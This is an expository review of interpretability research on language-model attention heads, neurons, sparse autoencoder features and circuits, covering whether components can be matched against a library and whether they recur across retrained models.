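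In four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each, the best concept heads were mostly different from the best token heads. Removing concept heads from Llama-2-7b made it worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but not at literal copying. Removing token heads left it unable to copy nonsense, although it could still translate. With 32 token heads removed, it paraphrased a sentence it had been asked to copy. Results for Pythia-6.9b, another of the four, were less clear.

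Random tokens don't form words, so the standard test gives concept heads little to copy. Some concept heads in Llama-2-7b do attend to the next random token, but their scores reach only about 0.20, so a search with a cutoff of 0.3 would probably miss them.

### Function-vector heads and in-context learning

Yin and Steinhardt question how much ordinary induction heads contribute when a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. They compare these heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task, such as "give the opposite". To identify a function-vector head, they average a head's output over many prompts for the same task and insert the average into prompts whose example answers have been shuffled. If this makes the correct answer more likely, the head must carry information about the task.

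One study compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common in seven of the models and only a small overlap in the others. However, the scores were correlated, and function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90 to 95% of all heads.

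This correlation can make an experiment misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads, the models became worse at learning from examples, as earlier studies had found. But when they kept the heads that also had high function-vector scores, removing induction heads did about as much damage as removing random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still did substantial damage.

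Olsson and colleagues had used a different measure, the improvement in prediction between the 50th and the 500th token. Yin and Steinhardt found that, on that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models got larger. The two studies' measurements are therefore compatible, but induction heads now look much less like a general explanation of in-context learning.

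A head's function can also change during training. Yin and Steinhardt followed individual heads in seven Pythia models and found induction heads by about step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, and many had started with high induction scores that later declined. They never saw a function-vector head turn into an induction head. A researcher testing one of these changing heads would label it an induction head early in training, but might not in the finished model.

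## Can every attention head in a model be matched against a library?

No one has yet matched every attention head in a model against a library. Two studies have tried, and each covers half of what a head does. One compares what a head copies with 20 relations, such as country to capital, and finds a match for about a fifth of the heads in GPT-2 XL. The other compares where a head attends with a collection of short Python programs. The best programs reproduce most of the attention in a typical head, but many of the well-matched heads attend mainly to the first token of the text, and the model works almost as well without them.

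### Matching what a head copies

*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) describes MAPS, a method that uses only a model's weights. It uses the matrix C from the weight-based copying test for induction heads. Column c<sub>s</sub> of this matrix shows how attending to token s affects every logit. In all but the largest model they tested, Elhelo and Geva first pass the token vectors through the model's first MLP.

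Each library entry is a relation R, stored as a list D<sub>R</sub> of token pairs such as (France, Paris) and (Egypt, Cairo). A head's score is the share of pairs for which the second token is among the k tokens that the head promotes most when it attends to the first:

φ<sub>R</sub> = (1/|D<sub>R</sub>|) Σ<sub>(s,t) ∈ D<sub>R</sub></sub> 1[t ∈ top<sub>k</sub>(c<sub>s</sub>)]

The bracket is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. For most relations, k is 10, or 25 in the Llama-3.1 models, whose larger vocabulary has more ways to write the same word. Suppose a head ranks Paris second for France, Cairo seventh for Egypt, Sofia twelfth for Bulgaria and Santiago fortieth for Chile. With k = 10, two of the four pairs count, so the score is 0.5.

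A head matches a relation if its score is at least 15%. This threshold is low, since the list for the Pythia models has 32 capitals and a head needs only five of them. To check whether heads pass by chance, Elhelo and Geva scored random matrices with the same average and spread as the real ones. In GPT-2 XL, 5 random matrices passed, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads. No random matrices passed in the other five models. A match is therefore unlikely to be chance, but a matched head may promote the right capital for only one country in six or seven.

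The number of matching heads varies widely between relations:

| Relation | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 12B | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | 71 | 23 | 3 | 14 |
| Country to capital | 60 | 31 | 5 | 26 |
| Adjective to comparative | 45 | 28 | 8 | 25 |
| Word to antonym | 12 | 15 | 5 | 11 |
| Word to homophone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Many heads map countries to their capitals, to different degrees, so no model has a single "capital head". Many heads also have more than one relation. In GPT-2 XL, 38% of the matched heads have relations from at least two of the four categories (algorithmic, knowledge, linguistic and translation), compared with 11% in Llama-3.1 70B. Some heads match a relation in reverse, lowering the logit of the capital instead of raising it.

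### Testing the relations on a running model

A head's weights show which tokens it would promote if it attended to a given token. Elhelo and Geva tested whether heads do this when the model runs. They ran prompts such as "This is a document about England", converted each head's output at the last token into logits, and checked whether "London" was among the top k. They then compared the resulting score with the one from the weights.

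In Llama-3.1 8B, the two scores correlated at 0.85 for country-to-capital, whether the head could attend to the whole prompt or only to the country. For word-to-last-letter, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.36 when the head could attend to the whole prompt. Pythia 12B showed a similar drop for name copying, from 0.86 to 0.57.

Head 8.11 in GPT-2 small shows why the scores can diverge. According to its weights, it copies 88% of names. It copied only 23% on the "This is a document about" prompt, but 92% on a prompt that began with examples of copying ("John->John; Donna->Donna;"). Its W<sub>OV</sub> was the same each time. The difference came from how strongly the head attended to the name. That depends on W<sub>QK</sub>, which MAPS doesn't examine.

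Elhelo and Geva also removed the highest-scoring heads for a relation and tested the model on questions that need it. For comparison, they removed the same number of random heads:

| Task | Model | Intact | Without the relation's heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | Pythia 12B | 97% | 0% | 95% |
| Country to language | Pythia 12B | 100% | 8% | 96% |
| Copying | Pythia 12B | 100% | 68% | 100% |
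| Country to capital | Llama-3.1 70B | 84% | 29% | 85% |
| Country to language | Llama-3.1 70B | 96% | 90% | 96% |
| Noun to pronoun | Llama-3.1 70B | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The Pythia results are strong evidence that the scores pick out heads the model uses. Removing the heads for capitals also left the model's accuracy on two unrelated tasks unchanged, at about 90%. But the test removes many heads at once, including some that don't pass the 15% threshold. For capitals in Pythia 12B, it removed 75 heads, although only 31 matched. Removing 150 heads for comparatives also cut accuracy on unrelated tasks from 92% to 63%.

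The results for Llama-3.1 70B are weaker. The model could still name a country's language after losing 133 heads, so either the method missed some of the heads that matter or other parts of the model can supply the answer.

### Describing heads without a fixed library

Most heads match none of the twenty relations, so Elhelo and Geva also used the language model GPT-4o to describe heads without a list of relations. For each head, they found the 30 tokens whose vectors W<sub>OV</sub> enlarges most relative to their original length, listed the five tokens that the head promotes for each, and asked GPT-4o whether the lists had a pattern.

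GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. The share was 60% to 96% in the middle and upper layers and 20% to 60% in the early and last layers. Some heads do things that few people would have thought to put in a library. One head in Pythia 6.9B maps each unit of time to a longer one: "weeks" to "months", "months" to "year" and "years" to "decade". Another maps historical figures to dates, such as "Roosevelt" to 1943 and 1941.

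Five graduate students checked GPT-4o's answers for 272 heads and agreed with it in 80% of cases about whether a pattern existed. In 87% of the disagreements, GPT-4o had described a pattern that wasn't there. These false patterns make up about 17% of the heads checked, so the share of heads with a real pattern and a description is probably closer to 45% than to 62%.

### Matching where a head looks

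In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) built a library for the other half of a head, its attention pattern. They ran four models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and recorded every head's attention patterns. They gave a language model a summary of one head's strongest attention weights and asked it for a Python function that takes a sentence and returns a table of weights. After scoring the function, they showed the language model the function's best and worst cases and let it revise the function once. The whole library cost about $150.

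The score is called intersection over union. For a head's pattern A and a program's pattern B,

IoU = Σ<sub>ij</sub> min(A<sub>ij</sub>, B<sub>ij</sub>) / Σ<sub>ij</sub> max(A<sub>ij</sub>, B<sub>ij</sub>)

A perfect copy scores 1. As an example, take one token whose head puts 85% of its attention on the first token of the text, and a program that always puts everything there:

| | First token | Previous token | Others | Total |
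|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Program | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Smaller value | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Larger value | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.15 |

The score is 0.85 / 1.15, or 0.74. In general, if a program puts a share p of the attention in the right place, it scores p / (2 − p).

Hayes and colleagues scored every head against the library and kept the best program for each. The best scores averaged 69% for GPT-2 small, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B. By the formula, these correspond to about 82%, 85% and 88% of the attention in the right place. BERT, whose heads can also attend to later tokens, scored much lower. The averages are somewhat uncertain, because a table in the paper's appendix lists 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. In the appendix, Hayes and colleagues also describe the Llama-3B matches as moderate compared with those in GPT-2, which is hard to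 reconcile with Llama-3B's higher average.

A program can score high and still explain a head poorly. The program in the example has only one rule, yet it reaches TinyLlama's average score. If the head's useful work is in the other 15% of its attention, the program captures none of it.

### Evidence that heads share programs

For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% of those in TinyLlama, the best program was one that the language model had written for a different head. Switching from a head's own program to the best one raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.61 in GPT-2, and from 0.28 to 0.67 in TinyLlama.

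Hayes and colleagues take this as a sign that some programs are general enough to fit many heads. A library needs such entries, just as it needs one full adder entry that fits every column of an adder. But the figures show that the programs were a poor fit for the heads they were written for. In TinyLlama, 99.9% of 704 heads is 703, so only one head did best with its own program. If each of the 704 programs had been equally likely to win, chance would have produced about one such head. The number of different programs among the best fits would be better evidence of reuse. Hayes and colleagues describe "a narrow set of recurring programs" in Llama-3B but give no number.

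The size of the library is also unclear. The abstract gives fewer than 1,000 programs for GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B, while the text gives 1,664, one for each head in four models (144 in BERT, 144 in GPT-2, 704 in TinyLlama and 672 in Llama-3B). Without Llama-3B the total would be 992, so the abstract may describe an earlier version of the library. On either count, the library is large for the number of parts it explains. By comparison, two entries, a half adder and a full adder, are enough to label all 240 adders in the multiplier c6288.

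### Replacing heads with programs

Because the programs can be run, Hayes and colleagues could replace a head's attention pattern with its program's output, leaving W<sub>OV</sub> unchanged. They started with the best-matched heads and gradually replaced more. They measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting the next token. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity on TinyStories by as little as 16%.

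That figure means little without a comparison, since a model might tolerate almost any change to those heads. The researchers tried two:

- **A program from the wrong category.** They had sorted the library into six categories, and gave each head a random program from one of the other five. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before they had replaced a tenth of the heads.
- **No output at all.** They set the head's output to zero. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B this did more damage than the matched programs at every level tested. In TinyLlama it did about the same damage until they had replaced roughly a quarter of the heads.

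The wrong programs show that the model is sensitive to where these heads attend. A wrong program is worse than no output because it makes the head copy information from places it wouldn't normally attend to. The categories are less well supported, since Hayes and colleagues checked whether the average patterns in different categories were clearly distinct and found that they weren't in any of the three models.

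Zeroing the head is the more informative comparison. The researchers report that they could replace 30% to 40% of heads without a significant loss on six sets of multiple-choice questions. But zeroing the same heads gave nearly the same accuracy as replacing them, until about half were zeroed in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. For those two models, the question sets mostly show that the best-matched heads are dispensable. The perplexity test is better evidence for the programs, because replacing heads with them in GPT-2 and Llama-3B raised perplexity less than zeroing did.

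Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, suggest a stricter comparison. They average a head's attention over a large body of text to get a fixed table of how much one type of token attends to another, whatever the context. Early in the training of three Pythia models, replacing every head's attention with such a table left the loss on real text unchanged. Later, around the time induction heads form, the replacement began to raise the loss. A program that explains what a head does with its context should therefore do better than the head's table, and Hayes and colleagues didn't test this.

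### Heads that attend to the first token

Many of the best matches are programs that attend mostly to the first token. These programs dominate the early layers in GPT-2, and Hayes and colleagues think most of the first heads they replaced were of this kind.

Such heads are common because softmax forces a head's attention weights to add up to 1, so a head with nothing to copy still has to put that weight somewhere. In trained models it tends to go to the first token, which is then called an attention sink, and the vector a head copies from this token is usually small. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) cites Gu and colleagues' finding that over 70% of heads show this behaviour, and Sok and colleagues' finding that removing heads with high sink scores barely affects accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

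However, a head that attends to the first token isn't necessarily idle. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that in models that handle several kinds of input, such as sound and images, removing some heads with high sink scores improved performance, while removing others with similar scores made it worse. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model can depend on the first token even when many of the heads that attend to that token can be removed with little harm.

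A head may also attend to the first token only by default, when the pattern it responds to is absent, as the induction heads in Elhage and colleagues' two-layer model do. In a short story with few repeated phrases, such a head could attend to the first token most of the time, so a program that always returns the first token would fit it well. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge the problem in Llama-3B, where many heads that look alike occasionally do something different. A truth table avoids this problem because it weights rare and common inputs equally.

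### Parts smaller than a head

Both libraries label whole heads, although a head often does several things. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports that even the main previous-token head in the model it studies puts only about 60% of its attention on the previous token.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, label smaller pieces. They use singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple terms:

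W<sub>QK</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> λ<sub>i</sub> q<sub>i</sub> k<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup>

Each term raises the attention between the current token and an earlier one when the current token's vector points along q<sub>i</sub> and the earlier token's along k<sub>i</sub>. The size of the increase depends on λ<sub>i</sub>. W<sub>OV</sub> is split in the same way. A language model then labels the three strongest terms of each matrix for every head in Llama 3.2-1B, so the labels cover both where a head attends and what it copies.

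In head 25 of layer 11, the second term of W<sub>QK</sub> connects words about festivals with words about months and holidays. When "pumpkin" follows "Halloween", the head attends from "pumpkin" to "Halloween" and copies Halloween-related information. Setting the term's coefficient, λ<sub>2</sub>, to zero weakened this attention. Other terms in the head relate to position, and a single label for the head would leave them out.

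The test with λ<sub>2</sub> matters more than the quality of the labels. Cho and colleagues warn that automatic labelling can produce plausible descriptions even for random directions, so a convincing label doesn't show that the direction means anything. The same caution applies to GPT-4o's descriptions of whole heads.

Other work also points to units smaller than a head. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) gives theoretical and experimental reasons to expect that these directions align with the features a head uses. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to CLIP, a model that connects images with text. They express each direction of W<sub>OV</sub> as a mixture of a few concepts from a fixed list. One direction is a mixture of several shades of red, and another combines late December, winter clothes and bare trees.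 The list is similar to a component library, but each direction matches a weighted blend of entries instead of a single one.

Cho and colleagues argue against sorting heads into named types at all. They instead place each head at a point in a continuous space, where nearby heads should behave alike. The evidence so far is modest, since distance in the space correlates only slightly with how similar the heads' attention patterns are.

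### How a matched head differs from a matched cut

When a program matches an adder's carry gate on the cut {a, b, c}, the match covers all eight input cases, so replacing the logic with the library's version does not change the chip's behavior.

A head has a clear boundary too, but its inputs are the vectors of all the tokens so far, which already include what earlier layers added. The MAPS library replaces these vectors with those of single tokens, so it ignores most of the earlier layers' contribution. The programs in Hayes and colleagues' library take the text as input, so each one has to reproduce the combined effect of the head and every layer before it. This is like describing a gate's whole fan-in cone, back to the chip's inputs. Having to reproduce the earlier layers as well may be one reason why simple positional programs do well and why many other heads score below 60%.

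Combining the two libraries would at least cover both halves of a head, so a head could have an entry such as "attends to the most recent country and promotes its capital". The published results don't show how many heads would match on both halves, because the main tests used different models. Elhelo and Geva studied GPT-2 small only to compare their results with heads that other researchers had already identified.

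Even a complete library of heads would leave out the MLPs. In a standard layer with vectors of length d, the attention heads have four matrices of d² weights each, and the MLP has two of 4d² each. The heads contain a third of the layer's weights, and W<sub>OV</sub> accounts for half of that third. Chip coverage is a share of all gates, including those in control logic that no library entry fits. By a similar measure, GPT-4o's descriptions of W<sub>OV</sub> in 62% of heads cover about a tenth of the weights in the model's layers.

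## Do the same components recur when a network is trained again?

Some components recur, but how many depends on the kind of component and on how researchers compare them. A retrained copy of a network has the same architecture and training data but a different random starting point, or seed. In small GPT-style models, attention heads in the first and last layers usually have a close counterpart in a retrained copy, but heads in the middle layers often don't. Only about 1 to 5% of individual neurons recur. Methods for extracting features and whole network circuits give different answers even on a single network, so it is hard to tell how much two networks actually differ.

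### The universality hypothesis

Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020 that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect them into circuits, and that the same features and circuits form in many different networks, which is known as the universality hypothesis. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) write in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* that if the hypothesis is largely true, researchers could build a "periodic table" of circuits and have a program consult it whenever they interpret a new model. If every network learns different circuits, studying one in detail is much less worthwhile.

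*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) adopts a distinction between strong and weak universality from earlier work by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda. Strong universality means that different networks learn the same components, while weak universality means that their components come from the same family but may be different members of it. Hardware has both cases. The carry function of a full adder is the same in every chip, but counters vary, so their library entry has to be a formula with blanks. If networks are only weakly universal, a library of their components would need many entries like the one for counters.

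Two networks can also be alike at one level and different at another. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish between networks that produce the same outputs, follow the same steps, represent the same information, or contain individual parts that do the same job. The benchmark circuits c499 and c1355, compared gate by gate, are alike only in that they produce the same outputs. Matching single parts against a library requires individual parts that do the same job.

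Retraining with a new seed is probably the smallest change one can make to a network, so Gurnee and colleagues use the similarity between retrained copies as a rough upper limit on the similarity to expect after larger changes. A component that doesn't recur in a retrained copy is unlikely to appear in another company's model.

### Matching heads between retrained copies

Induction heads are the best-documented recurring component, but researchers found them by looking for one known behaviour. Bali and colleagues instead compared all the heads in a model with those in its retrained copies, without first deciding what any head does.

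The study covered 1,210 models in 26 configurations. Twenty-four configurations were small models with 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLPs, trained with one of two algorithms. Each of these was trained 50 times. The other two were versions of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, and each was trained five times.

To score a head, they compare its attention patterns with those of heads in another copy:

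1. For each prompt, write out each head's attention pattern as one long list of weights. Take the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths as vectors. It is 1 if the patterns are identical and 0 if they never put weight in the same place.
2. Average the similarity over all prompts.
3. Do this for every head in the same layer of the other copy, and keep the highest result.
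4. Average these best matches over all the other copies.

For example, if a head's best match scores 0.95 in one copy and 0.62 in another, its stability over those two copies is 0.785. The score doesn't depend on the order of the heads or on how each network's internal vectors are rotated.

In a model with eight layers and eight heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer and fell to about 0.70 in the fifth before rising again. Other deep models had the same dip, with the least stable layer between 40% and 80% of the way through. The gap between the most and least stable layers widened as models got deeper.

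Bali and colleagues also allowed matches from any layer, in case a head's counterpart was in a different layer of the retrained network. Scores rose slightly, but the dip remained. Most heads' best matches were still in the same layer, although heads in the middle layers matched neighbouring layers more often than other heads did.

The early and late layers may look more stable than they are because the heads within them resemble one another. If all eight heads in a layer attend mostly to the first token, each will be easy to match in any copy. Bali and colleagues found that middle-layer heads differed most from the others in their own layer, which makes good matches harder to find. The method also lets several heads match the same head in another copy, so a high average doesn't mean the two layers contain the same set of heads.

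### Weight decay and the residual stream

The training method affects how well a model's heads recur. Layers with larger weights in their query matrices, W<sub>Q</sub>, tended to be less stable, so Bali and colleagues compared Adam, a common training algorithm, with AdamW, a version that includes weight decay. Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step.

With AdamW, heads were clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLPs, and the models predicted text about as well as before. The shallow models with MLPs gained little, possibly because their weights had not grown much even without weight decay. Developers commonly use weight decay for large language models, so the AdamW results are probably the better guide to them. But no model in the study had more than 124 million parameters, and the widening gap with depth gives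 some reason to expect less stable heads in larger models.

The residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it. Two copies could therefore compute similar information using different heads, which would explain why they behave alike. However, Bali and colleagues measured the residual stream differently from the heads, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each copy, CKA records how similar the vectors for every pair of inputs are, and compares the two sets of similarities. Rotating all of a copy's vectors doesn't change the score. A CKA score of 0.9 and a best-match score of 0.7 are on different scales, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much more stable the residual stream is.

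Unstable heads can still be important. Bali and colleagues removed heads one at a time and compared the resulting damage with each head's stability. The correlations within each layer were small and noisy, but in deeper layers the less stable heads tended to matter more. Many of the heads that Hayes and colleagues matched most easily with programs were dispensable. A library built from the most reliable matches could therefore leave out much of what a network does.

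### What similar attention patterns can hide

Cosine similarity gives most weight to the largest entries in an attention pattern. Suppose at some token, one head puts all its attention on the first token of the text, while another puts 80% there and 20% on a word it copies. Their cosine similarity is 0.8 / √(0.8² + 0.2²), or 0.97. Intersection over union, the measure Hayes and colleagues used, gives 0.67 for the same pair. The 20% could account for the second head's entire contribution, since attention to the first token often copies very little.

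Short prompts also raise the score. The first token can attend only to itself, and the second has only two choices, so even unrelated heads agree to some extent at the start of a text. Simple heads show how large this effect is:

| Heads compared | 5 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first token, and always the previous token | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Always the first token, and all tokens equally | 0.68 | 0.30 |

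Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as they lengthened prompts from 5 to 50 tokens. They attribute this to the greater variety of interactions between tokens in longer prompts. Stability may also have fallen partly because this automatic agreement disappears, in which case the longer prompts measure stability more accurately.

The choice of test sentences can also affect which components appear to match. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how small Pythia models use context to interpret ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In Pythia-14M, two heads in layer 3 learned to attend from "lamb" to the word before it. When the phrase was changed to "friendly sort of lamb", one head still attended to "friendly". The other attended mainly to "of", so it was mostly attending to the previous token, whatever it was. A comparison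 that used only the original sentences could have matched these two heads with each other.

Even the more robust head had a narrow role. When a verb settled the meaning, as in "He swung the bat", other heads in layer 6 attended to the verb. The larger Pythia-410M had several heads that were robust to both changes. Rivière and Trott also repeated their analysis of Pythia-14M's training on its other seeds, and mention that heads specialise differently between seeds.

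Bali and colleagues' score doesn't measure what a head copies. Two heads with the same attention pattern would score as a perfect match even if one raised a token's logit and the other lowered it.

### Universal neurons

Gurnee and colleagues carried out a similar search for neurons. They ran five retrained copies of GPT-2 medium on 100 million tokens and recorded when each neuron became active. For every neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each other copy whose activity correlated most strongly with its own.

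With so many neurons to choose from, some will correlate by chance, so Gurnee and colleagues subtracted a baseline, which was the best correlation with random mixtures of each layer's neurons. If single neurons have no special role, these mixtures should match just as well. The team called a neuron universal if its average best correlation exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5, a cutoff they acknowledge is arbitrary.

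Of the 98,304 neurons, 1,253 passed, or about 1.3%. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and about 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Three models aren't enough to tell whether larger models have fewer universal neurons. A neuron with a good match in one copy usually had good matches in all the others, so the universal neurons form a recognisable group.

Most of them also have a simple description, which makes them good candidates for a library:

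- Some respond to a particular word or letter. For 18 of the 26 letters, at least one neuron responds most strongly to the letter itself and less strongly to tokens that begin with it.
- Some respond to the previous token, to the position in the text, or to grammatical features such as plurals and negation.
- Some respond to a topic, such as medicine or places in Canada.
- Some, mostly in later layers, raise or lower the probability of a group of tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050.
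- A few make attention heads attend more to the first token, which effectively switches them off.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked universal neurons through the training of five GPT-2 models. They appeared early and became more common, and over 80% of those found at one stage were still universal at later stages. Removing them significantly worsened the models' predictions.

Retrained copies could have the same features despite the low percentage. Many neurons respond to several unrelated features, and each copy could distribute those features differently among its neurons. To test this, researchers need to find the features themselves.

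### When the tool disagrees with itself

The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that researchers train on the internal vectors of the network they want to study. It learns a long list of directions e<sub>i</sub> and rewrites each vector h as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ b + Σ<sub>i</sub> z<sub>i</sub> e<sub>i</sub>

Here b is a constant vector, and for any given input almost all the amounts z<sub>i</sub> are zero. Researchers treat each direction as a feature and often name it by looking at the texts in which its z<sub>i</sub> is large.

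In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the autoencoder's random seed, keeping the language model and the data fixed. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M, then paired the features to maximize total similarity, once by input weights and once by output weights. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% were shared. For autoencoders with four times as many features, trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

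The share of features without a counterpart fell only slowly as more autoencoders were trained. With nine autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in each still had no counterpart in any of the others. Some unmatched features had convincing descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way of dividing up a network's internal vectors, rather than a complete list of the features the network uses. They trained each network only once, so all of the disagreement came from the autoencoders, and their experiment doesn't test whether retrained networks have the same features.

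This disagreement does limit what researchers could find by comparing networks with autoencoders, though. If two autoencoders agree on only 42% of the features in one network, they can hardly be expected to agree on more when applied to two different networks, even if both networks have exactly the same features.

### Different features in the same space

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, with 16,384 features each, on the seventh layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they appeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% were unstable, appearing in at most 5%. On average, a feature reappeared in about three quarters of the other autoencoders. This is more agreement than Paulo and Belrose found, but Gerasimov and colleagues used fewer features, a different model and a looser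 matching rule that compared only the directions e<sub>i</sub>.

The unstable features mattered less than the stable ones. Removing four times as many of them did less damage to both the reconstruction of the internal vectors and the model's predictions. Unstable features more often responded to punctuation or fragments of words, while stable ones more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles or groups of related meanings.

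Unstable features also had something in common across seeds. Although the individual directions differed, together they covered much the same part of the vector space. A three-dimensional example shows how this is possible. Suppose one autoencoder finds the first three directions below and another finds the last three:

```
autoencoder 1:   (1, 0, 0)         (0, 1, 0)         (0, 0, 1)
autoencoder 2:   (2, 2, -1) / 3    (2, -1, 2) / 3    (-1, 2, 2) / 3
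```

Each autoencoder's set of directions can express any vector in the space, but the highest cosine similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 2/3. With a cutoff of 0.7, the two autoencoders share no features. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data in which 20 of the 100 true features lay in a two-dimensional plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They say this explains how instability can arise, but doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

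The type of autoencoder also makes a large difference. This table compares four types on the same layer of GPT-2, each using about 60 features at a time:

| Type | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Among these four, the better an autoencoder reconstructed the vectors, the fewer stable features it had. The network was the same throughout, so these percentages cannot measure how universal its features are.

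Some of the stability does come from the network. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights, most of the stable features disappeared. Automatic descriptions of the features still scored well, so those scores wouldn't have revealed the difference. It would make more sense to build a library only from features that recur across many autoencoders. Gerasimov and colleagues initialized new autoencoders with such a collection, and these had more stable features and reconstructed the vectors almost as well.

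A direct test of universality would need several autoencoders trained on each of several retrained networks. The features are universal to the extent that they differ no more between networks than between autoencoders trained on the same network. Researchers could compare which inputs activate each feature, as Gurnee and colleagues did for neurons, but they couldn't compare the features' directions, because two networks may arrange their internal vectors differently.

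Comparing activity in this way also allows comparison across architectures. A library of attention heads would be no use for Mamba, for example, a language model architecture that has none. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who identified corresponding autoencoder features in language models with different architectures. Autoencoders trained on the same network often find different features, so a match in another architecture is fairly strong evidence that a feature is universal, while a missing match is weak evidence that it isn't.

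### Circuits for whole tasks

Parts might also recur as groups. Rivière and Trott found that Pythia models became markedly better at interpreting ambiguous words around steps 1,000 and 2,000 of training. They note that this timing partly agrees with work by Tigges and colleagues (2024) and others on how different mechanisms develop across model sizes and seeds. However, similar timing is only indirect evidence that the networks contain the same circuits.

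To find the circuit for a task, researchers usually run a model on a prompt and on a slightly altered prompt with a different answer. They then replace the output of one component in the first run with its output from the second, and measure how much the answer changes. Faster methods estimate this effect for every component at once. The components with the largest effects form the circuit.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether such circuits are consistent across examples of a task and specific to that task. They studied six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the top 10% of components as that example's circuit. They counted a component as part of the task's circuit if it appeared in at least half of those circuits.

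| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent but not specific to a task. Removing the circuit for a different task did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, including 14 MLP blocks and one head that attends mostly to the first token. Circuits of neurons were specific to a task, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. Circuits of autoencoder features in one model, Gemma-2-2B, behaved much like the neuron circuits.

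A library entry made of heads and MLP blocks would match nearly every task, like labelling a netlist with only single gates, but one made of neurons would often fail to match other examples of its own task.

The result also depends heavily on the search method. Li and Subramani used two methods and measured the overlap between circuits as the number of components in both divided by the number in at least one. The two methods found circuits for the same task that overlapped by only 0.23, while the more consistent method found circuits for two different tasks that overlapped by 0.56. If researchers searched a network with one method and its retrained copy with the other, they could easily mistake the difference between methods for a difference between networks.

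A model may also use several circuits for a single task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made variants of four tasks by changing the wording, the complexity or the kind of words involved. They found a circuit for one variant and tested how well it reproduced the model's behaviour on another. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did.

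One task required the model to remember which object was in which box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list recovered 93% of the model's performance on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth. Completing a repeated sequence, which induction heads do, was the exception, as all nine of its pairs worked in both directions.

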